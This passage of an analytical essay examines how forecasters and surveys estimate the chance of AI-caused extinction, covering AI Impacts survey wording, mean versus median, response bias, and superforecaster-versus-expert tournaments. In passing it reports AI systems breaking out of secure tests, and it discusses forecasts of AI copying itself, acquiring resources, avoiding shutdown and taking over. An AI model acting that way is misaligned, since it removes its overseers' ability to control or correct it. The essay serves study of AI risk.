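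The range does not settle that last disagreement. A cautious government could judge each option by its worst expected result within the range, which here comes at 20 per cent, and choose the pause. This applies maximin to expected values, and it gives a lot of influence to whoever sets the top of the range. The bottom also matters, because if it were one in a million, the tests would save only about 800 lives at that end and would no longer be clearly worthwhile.

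Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar approach. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. That is a stricter test than the one in the table, because a policy can be rejected on the lowest estimate alone. Four weeks of tests would pass only if they had other benefits, such as finding security faults. The same commenter asked whether policies should also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

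Another approach is to give some probabilities in the range more weight than others. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, allowed for uncertainty about each input and reached a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, with the risk more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. But someone who maximises expected value will average the weighted probabilities into one number. If 0.1 and 20 per cent are equally likely to be right, the overall chance is just over 10 per cent, and the best choice is the same as for someone who started with that single figure.

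### What makes a number more than a mood

For others to examine an estimate, it needs at least a defined event and a date. Robbins grants points to both Pinker and Alexander but calls the maths "nonsense" as long as nobody has defined superintelligence. Dates are easy to misreport. While criticising Hubinger's estimate, Shendruk changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which is a much stronger claim.

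A probability of extinction is also easier to interpret if the forecaster states what they assume people will do. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that astronomers can give the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody intervenes, but that AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A forecaster who gives a p(doom) of 10 per cent might already be assuming a great deal of safety work. A government deciding whether to adopt a policy needs estimates of the risk with and without it.

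Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to publish their evidence and methods. But forecasters still need to check the inputs to a published derivation, which requires related questions that resolve sooner.

Harford describes one attempt, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasters for decades. The project uses AI systems to forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses long before then.

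A forecasting question may be easy to check but unimportant. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the site defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition was too weak to guide policy.

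Well-chosen questions about earlier events can show which forecaster's estimate of extinction deserves more trust. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. The first also sees a 40 per cent chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills a thousand people by 2030, and the second sees a 4 per cent chance. Someone who trusted them equally at first should place 91 per cent of their trust in the first forecaster if the disaster happens, and 38 per cent if it does not. This test works only if the forecasters' reasons for expecting such disasters are also their reasons for expecting extinction. Soares expects no warning disaster, so a few years without one would be little evidence against his view. He would have to name something else that should happen before extinction, such as a change in how AI systems behave as they become more capable,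 for his view to be tested.

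## What AI researchers answer when asked for a number

Few AI researchers have published a p(doom), but thousands have given one in surveys. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 and released the results of the latest in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted safety research given higher priority.

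Alexander cites these answers against the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to promote their products. They are good evidence against it, since most of the respondents had no product to promote.

More than half of the answers were 10 per cent or higher, so the median, or middle answer, was at least 10 per cent, compared with usually 5 per cent in the earlier surveys. This apparent doubling could come from comparing different versions of the question. AI Impacts uses three, and one already had a median of 10 per cent in 2023. The words Alexander quotes appear in all three, so they don't identify which version produced the new figure. If it was the one with the 10 per cent median, the estimate may have barely changed.

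Alexander thinks researchers would probably give higher numbers now than in 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That fits Alexander's guess, but people can want a slowdown for other reasons, such as fear of unemployment.

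### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the three versions of the question, all of which are about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One gives the cause as "future AI advances", another as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third repeats the first cause but adds a limit of 100 years. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random. In 2023 the median answer was 10 per cent for the version about control and 5 per cent for the other two.

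These answers are inconsistent. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same error about an invasion of Poland. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But perhaps some of those who saw the general version had not thought of loss of control, and would have given a higher number if someone had mentioned it.

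The doubling of the median makes the effect look larger than it was. The share of respondents who answered 10 per cent or more ranged only from 41.2 to 51.4 per cent across the three versions, according to a passage from the survey paper quoted by IFLScience. People without a calculation to work from tend to choose round numbers, and the medians in these surveys have always been exactly 5 or 10 per cent. When many people answer 5 and many others answer 10, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

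Limiting the question to the next century made little difference to the mean answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 per cent without the time limit, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 14.4 per cent with it. Respondents may have believed that nearly nine-tenths of the danger falls within the century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

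None of the three versions separates extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts included both to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity's future, even if some people survived. It concedes that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and AI researchers often express more concern about those. A median of 5 per cent for the combined outcome is therefore compatible with a much lower median for extinction.

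Other surveys asked about events that are much easier to bring about. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), posted online years after the survey it reports, asked experts how likely superintelligence was to turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. According to Carlsmith, Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses an even lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

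| Survey | Event | Time limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances | None | Median 5 per cent |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same outcome from inability to control AI | None | Median 10 per cent |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same outcome from AI advances | 100 years | Median 5 per cent |
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | A "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity | None | 31 per cent |
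| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion | Five years | Over 10 per cent for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | Expert median 62 per cent |

The 272 experts answered a second time, assuming that companies and governments would take practical precautions. The number of risks above 10 per cent then fell from 18 to five. Few surveys make this comparison, though governments need it when deciding whether to act.

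### Why the mean is three times the median

In 2023 the general version had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Ten invented answers reproduce the pattern:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 70.

The median is 5 per cent, the mean is 16.4 per cent, and four of the ten people gave at least 10 per cent. The two highest answers make up nearly three-quarters of the total. If the person who said 70 had said 20, the mean would fall to 11.4 per cent and the median would not change. Since nobody can answer below zero, very low answers can't pull the mean down by much.

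Someone who trusts every respondent equally and wants to calculate an expected value should use the mean. The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks. IFLScience confused the two when it reported the median, 5 per cent, as the "mean prediction". The actual mean was more than three times as high.

### Who answered and who did not

AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people in 2023, everyone it could find who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,778 responses and reports a response rate of 15 per cent. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

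Surveys of volunteers can produce very high estimates. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a question adapted from the general version, and their mean answer before the event began was 50.5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this figure and the original survey's partly to attendees having chosen to come. But the question also differed, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

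AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by offering respondents $50, sending many reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Women were less likely to respond and gave less extreme answers in both directions. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall estimate.

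Critics may also distrust the organisers. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* describes Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations under several logos, including the institute's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though it says this was not a careful experiment.

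The best evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the headline median of 5 per cent comes from respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts looked at this group separately, and its median was also 5 per cent. But the survey form explained "very little" as "I can't remember thinking about this", so a person who chose that option and answered 5 per cent had probably not reached the figure by any argument.

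On a crude calculation, if all the researchers who did not reply would have answered zero, the median for everyone contacted would be zero, but the mean would still be about 2.4 per cent (0.15 × 16.2). That is above the 1 per cent at which Mueller would take a terrorist bomb very seriously, though the AI figure includes disempowerment as well as extinction.

### Whether the respondents can forecast

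Researchers who are expert at building AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects, and AI Impacts accepts that their forecasts are unreliable. The answers vary so widely that most must be far from the truth, even if the median answer is close to it. AI Impacts gives two reasons for publishing them anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys refute that. Second, governments have to guess about the future whenever they regulate a technology or leave it alone, and AI Impacts thinks the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of the official who has to decide.

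Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated progress but had done better than superforecasters. That is a reason to listen to AI researchers about what AI systems will soon be able to do, but it is much weaker support for their estimates of extinction risk, which also depends on how governments and companies behave.

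People who write 5 per cent may also mean something far smaller. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the risk of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

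AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt they had to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that many respondents gave far more than 10 per cent, which is hard to explain as an attempt to write a tiny probability, and that people who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. These are good replies to the idea that respondents were merely rounding, but they don't show that the same people would keep to 5 per cent after reading about lightning. AI Impacts knows of only one such result and notes that the lower answers might be the less reliable ones. Repeating the experiment on AI researchers would be more informative than either argument.

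### The claim that half of researchers say 10 per cent

In one version of these surveys, about half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Individual answers varied widely, and included both zero and 50 per cent. People often summarise this result by saying that half of AI researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, which wrongly suggests that half the field agreed on one number. The summary also leaves out disempowerment and generalises from the respondents to all AI researchers.

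The share is not "half" for every question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question. The 38 per cent comes from a question that every respondent received, about how good or bad it would be for humans if machines came to outperform them at every task. That share gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example.

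Even the paper seems to contain an error. The passage in IFLScience refers to respondents who gave a "greater than 10 percent" chance. If 51.4 percent had done so for any version of the question, the median for that version would have been above 10 percent. None was, so the correct wording must be "at least 10 percent".

A summary can be both short and accurate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build superintelligence, reports the 38 per cent figure and includes both the "at least" and the condition that someone develops AI able to outperform humans on all tasks.

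### What the answers reveal about respondents' reasoning

When a survey requires a probability, respondents give one, even if they would otherwise have said only that AI could cause extinction. Their answers are stated estimates, and an average of thousands of them is still not derived from explicit premises. AI Impacts invites a random subset of respondents to explain some of their answers, but a reader cannot tell from a percentage alone whether the respondent worked through six premises, as Carlsmith did, or thought for a few seconds.

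Many respondents seem not to derive the risk from their other forecasts. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's date. Less time to prepare is a reason to expect a worse outcome, yet the medians for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5 and 10 per cent. Good news about safety may have offset the effect for some respondents, and rounding could hide a small rise.

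The answers show that people can expect AI to go well and still see a serious chance of disaster. Grace, Stewart and colleagues found that 68.3 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. A journalist could truthfully describe this group, about a third of all respondents, as either hopeful or alarmed.

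Researchers who give a probability of extinction are not necessarily worried about it. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that most are not concerned about an existential threat, based on a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey, objects that only 4 per cent of the people contacted responded. The two sets of results could both be right, because a researcher whose main worry is misinformation can still answer 5 per cent when asked about extinction.

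Grace told New Scientist, in a remark the Washington Examiner repeats, that the precise figure matters much less than the fact that most researchers see a "non-minuscule risk". The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers regard extinction or disempowerment as more than a bare possibility, but they help little in choosing between 5 and 10 per cent.

Later surveys may be less informative, because respondents can now read what their colleagues said. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked large language models the general version of the question, word for word. The models' answers centred on about 10 per cent, probably because their training text included reports of the surveys. A person who remembers the same reports could give the same answer without assessing the danger.

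## Superforecasters and AI experts: what their disagreement shows

People who answer surveys about extinction never have to defend their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has paid AI experts and superforecasters to explain theirs to each other. In its two main studies, the superforecasters gave much lower odds of extinction. Because superforecasters are known for judging likelihood well, a critic could take the gap as evidence that the experts are treating extinction as probable merely because it is possible. But the gap could also arise because the superforecasters rely too heavily on how slowly the world has usually changed, or because the organisers recruited unusually worried experts. The institute has published enough data for a rough check of each explanation.

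### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts were AI researchers, while others worked on subjects such as biology or on existential risk in general. Participants forecast and debated in four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast accurately.

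*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the median answers about AI. "Catastrophe" here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13 per cent | 12 per cent |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38 per cent | 3 per cent |

The median AI expert thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction by nuclear weapons and by disease, but the gap was much wider for AI.

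Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They would find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong.

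Scott Alexander suggested a simpler reason, that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction. They discussed the subject for a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions, which might not have been enough time to absorb it.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tested that suggestion in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" experts whom they expected to put it above 10 per cent, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

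The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's position.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Many people who warn about AI use a broader definition. If machines took permanent control but left billions of people alive and prosperous, Carlsmith would probably call it an existential catastrophe, though it would not meet the study's definition.

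At the start, the median sceptic gave 0.1 per cent and the median concerned participant gave 25 per cent. Two months later the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the news may have narrowed the gap as much as the debate did.

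Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Both knew, for example, that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. That doubt accounts for part of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median estimate was 1 per cent, ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32 per cent, still about thirty times the sceptics'.

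Several sceptics made the same complaint that Mueller makes about security planners. They accepted that AI systems might develop dangerous goals but said the theoretical arguments showed only that this was possible. A concerned participant summarised the objection well, writing that describing a route to catastrophe does little to support a probability estimate.

The groups also started from opposite defaults. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right for it to survive. Multiplying the probabilities of the items on either list tends to support the view of the group that wrote it, as with Carlsmith's premises and the four ways to survive.

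### What would change their minds

The organisers then looked for "cruxes", which in this study meant questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 per cent chance and the median sceptic 1 per cent.

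Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 0.2 per cent | 22.9 per cent | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22 per cent | 30.5 per cent | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196 per cent | 19.4 per cent | 19.2 |

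Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22 per cent chance that METR will find the abilities. The gap they should expect after the result is therefore

(0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2) = 21.6 points,

about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of disagreement and put the reduction at about 5 per cent. Most of it comes from Yael worrying less if METR finds nothing. If METR does find these abilities, the two will be further apart.

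According to Marks, AI systems broke out of secure tests in 2026. This is relevant to the question but does not settle it, because the answer depends on all three abilities.

It would have been surprising to find a crux that changed the sceptics' minds, for a mathematical reason. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event that the crux asks about. Since P(U) cannot be smaller than P(C) × P(U | C),

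P(C) ≤ P(U) / P(U | C).

If a sceptic puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and would raise it to 1 per cent after seeing C, they can think C at most 10 per cent likely. More generally, anyone confident that a disaster will not happen must also be confident that they will not see strong evidence for it.

Some news would probably drive the groups further apart. The concerned group would become more worried if fewer than three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. If at least three did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's would not change. For both groups, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants saw such a change as a sign that convincing new evidence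 had appeared.

These conditional forecasts were not very stable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about AI killing increasing numbers of people in two separate events, their median forecast was that such events would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37 per cent. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17 per cent, lower than their forecast if the events did not happen. One participant gave 90 per cent and another gave 6. Some concerned participants may have thought that early disasters would provoke a strong response from governments.

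### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed more when the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and included less extreme outcomes. The organisers asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, halve the human population, or reduce average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

| Period | Median concerned participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
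| 2100 to 2200 | 3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1 per cent | 20 per cent |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40 per cent | 30 per cent |

The columns do not add up exactly because a different person can supply the median in each row.

Both groups also expected AI to surpass people in more than 95 per cent of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with sceptics giving this a 90 per cent chance and the concerned group 88 per cent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics argued that many uncommon but important tasks would still require people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

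Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, but the figures do not show that the groups agree about extinction, because the outcomes in the table could include a century of misery followed by recovery. When asked how likely AI was to deliberately cause extinction by 2100, the concerned group gave a median of 12 per cent, 600 times the sceptics' median of 0.02 per cent.

"Sceptic" is also a slightly misleading name for people who saw a 30 per cent chance of such severe harm. Many of them found even their own low estimates of extinction worrying, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They disagreed with the concerned group about how likely the disaster was, but some would have supported similar precautions.

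### How their AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. For four of those about AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what happened. Three of the results were scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was a gold-medal performance by AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

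| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| QuALITY (reading) | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| Average | 9.7 per cent | 24.6 per cent |

Both groups had expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The experts had given the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. After that result alone, someone who had trusted the groups equally about AI progress should trust the experts with about 79 per cent confidence, since 8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) = 0.79. The other results add less evidence than they seem to, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would probably have been wrong about all four.

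Todd's October 2026 comparison of forecasts with results put the two groups in the same order.

But superforecasters did better on green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. In both fields the experts had predicted faster change, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology.

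Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat members of the public but did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about AI than the others.

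### Newer estimates from people and from AI

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe of the same scale as the tournament's, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100.

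The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the experts to imagine slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08 per cent | 1 per cent |
| By 2050 | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
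| By 2100 | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |

Forecasters on both sides said that faster progress would leave less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

The panel's superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause one of these smaller disasters, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, by the end of 2050. The experts gave 62 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

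In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the AI forecasting project that Harford described, now named the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Each week, leading AI models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The published figure is the median of four models' probabilities.

In the launch forecasts of 10 September, the chance of AI causing the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47 per cent by 2030, 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100. Harford reports less than 5 per cent for 2050, perhaps because the weekly figure fell after the launch or because his number is a mistake. The four models' own estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, so a different choice of models could easily have moved the median.

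The AI forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are higher than the expert panel's. One reason to take them seriously, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July. But the models can read published estimates of AI risk while preparing their own, so their forecasts are not independent evidence for those estimates.

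The same article contrasts its figures with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within decades, which it attributes to Amodei. Amodei was estimating the chance of a much broader outcome, so even specialists in forecasting can mistake an estimate of one event for an estimate of another.

### Signs of a slide from possible to probable

If experts had come to treat possible outcomes as probable, their estimates should be unusually high on questions where they have scenarios but little data. Karger and colleagues found this pattern among the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk, who made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These forecasters also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were, perhaps because they spent much of their time with people who shared their worries and had come to think of high estimates as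 normal.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for other dangers. Some participants may therefore have been more inclined than others to assign a high probability to any frightening scenario.

But the same pattern could come from consistent beliefs. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans would make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later, and the concerned participants did expect AI to surpass humans within decades.

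The collaboration provides a better test. Someone who relies on the mere possibility of disaster has little reason to lower an estimate while the disaster remains possible. Three of the eleven concerned participants lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take an interest, and the group named other evidence that would reassure it. If experts agreed by 2030 on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 per cent to 2 per cent, even though a company could still ignore the solution. This suggests at least some of them were thinking about how likely each step was.

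It does not show that they judged those steps correctly. An estimate can respond to news and still be ten times too high if the person started from a vivid scenario and adjusted too little. The unstable answers about early disasters suggest that some of the numbers had weak support.

### Signs of too much trust in the past

A forecaster who relies too much on base rates, meaning how often something has happened before, should do well when the world changes slowly and badly when it changes fast. The superforecasters' results fit this pattern, since they were more accurate than the experts on hydrogen and carbon removal but less accurate on AI. In the collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that sceptics tended to assume the world usually changes slowly.

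The expert panel's forecasts give a rough estimate of how much this might matter. The median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If the tournament's superforecasters had assumed slow progress and now assumed rapid progress, the same fivefold increase would raise their estimate for extinction from 0.38 per cent to 1.9 per cent. That is still below the AI experts' 3 per cent, and the increase is probably too large, because the superforecasters must have given some weight to rapid progress already.

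Misjudging the speed of AI progress would explain even less of the gap in the collaboration. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance of very powerful AI by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group did, but their median probability of existential catastrophe was about 200 times lower. Most of the disagreement was about what such systems would do and whether anyone could stop them.

Base rates do not clearly favour the sceptics on those questions. A sceptic could point out that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and a concerned participant could answer that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Neither group could show that its comparison was the right one.

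### How much depends on who took part

If selection explains the gap, experts recruited another way should give different answers. The panel's experts gave a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, less than half the 12 per cent that the tournament's AI experts gave four years earlier. AI had meanwhile advanced faster than either group expected, which should have pushed the estimate up. The wording of the questions may have differed slightly, but the lower estimate suggests that the tournament had attracted AI experts who were more worried than most.

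Estimates vary similarly among people with good forecasting records. Samotsvety, the team of successful forecasters in Alexander's example about impeachment, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this figure is not directly comparable with 0.38 per cent, but it shows that some skilled forecasters are as worried as many AI safety researchers.

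The collaboration's organisers created most of the gap by choosing participants who disagreed. That was a sensible way to find out why people disagree, but it means the difference between 0.12 and 20 per cent does not measure how far superforecasters and AI experts differ in general. Two of the eleven sceptics were domain experts, and several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-range forecasts.

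Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on questions that were mostly about politics and economics and closed within a year or two. On such questions, a forecast of little change is often right, so the selection may have favoured people who rely on base rates.

Selection explains why the gap is larger in some studies than in others but does not show who is right. People who study AI risk may have been afraid of it beforehand, or studying it may have made them afraid.

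### Why short-term skill may not carry over

The main argument for trusting superforecasters is their record, which comes from questions with much shorter horizons than those about AI catastrophe. In the forecasting project that compared them with other participants, the average question was open for 214 days. Research on 25-year forecasts has found that experts can beat simple extrapolation on some subjects, but they are much less accurate than on two-year forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over the periods in their study.

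People who forecast elections and prices also learn quickly when they are wrong. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were a poor fit for existential risk because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. Forecasters have no past human extinctions to learn from either.

The resolved questions are an imperfect substitute. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which is partly why the formula that assumed no change did well. A forecaster can score well on such questions by always predicting that nothing unusual will happen, even with no skill at recognising the rare exceptions. Questions about AI benchmarks are closer to the subject, but accuracy on them measures understanding of AI progress rather than the ability to predict whether a powerful system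 would kill people.

The tournament's organisers lacked outcomes to check the forecasts against, so they tested how well participants predicted each other's forecasts instead. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Their skill at this may be a sign of good judgement, since predicting what people with other views will say takes some understanding. But it may only show that people with ordinary opinions find it easier to guess the ordinary opinion.

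Even humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to show which group was right. Suppose someone trusts the median superforecaster and the median AI expert equally today. The superforecaster gave humanity a 99.62 per cent chance of surviving to 2100, and the expert gave it 97 per cent. If humanity survives, that person's trust in the superforecaster should rise from 50 per cent to only 50.7 per cent.

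The next large set of tournament questions closes in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he has, that would be strong evidence that the experts had judged the speed of AI progress better. But the sceptics in the collaboration already expected very powerful AI within the century, and most of them could accept that it had arrived earlier than they expected and still doubt that it would kill everyone.

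## What a described path to extinction proves

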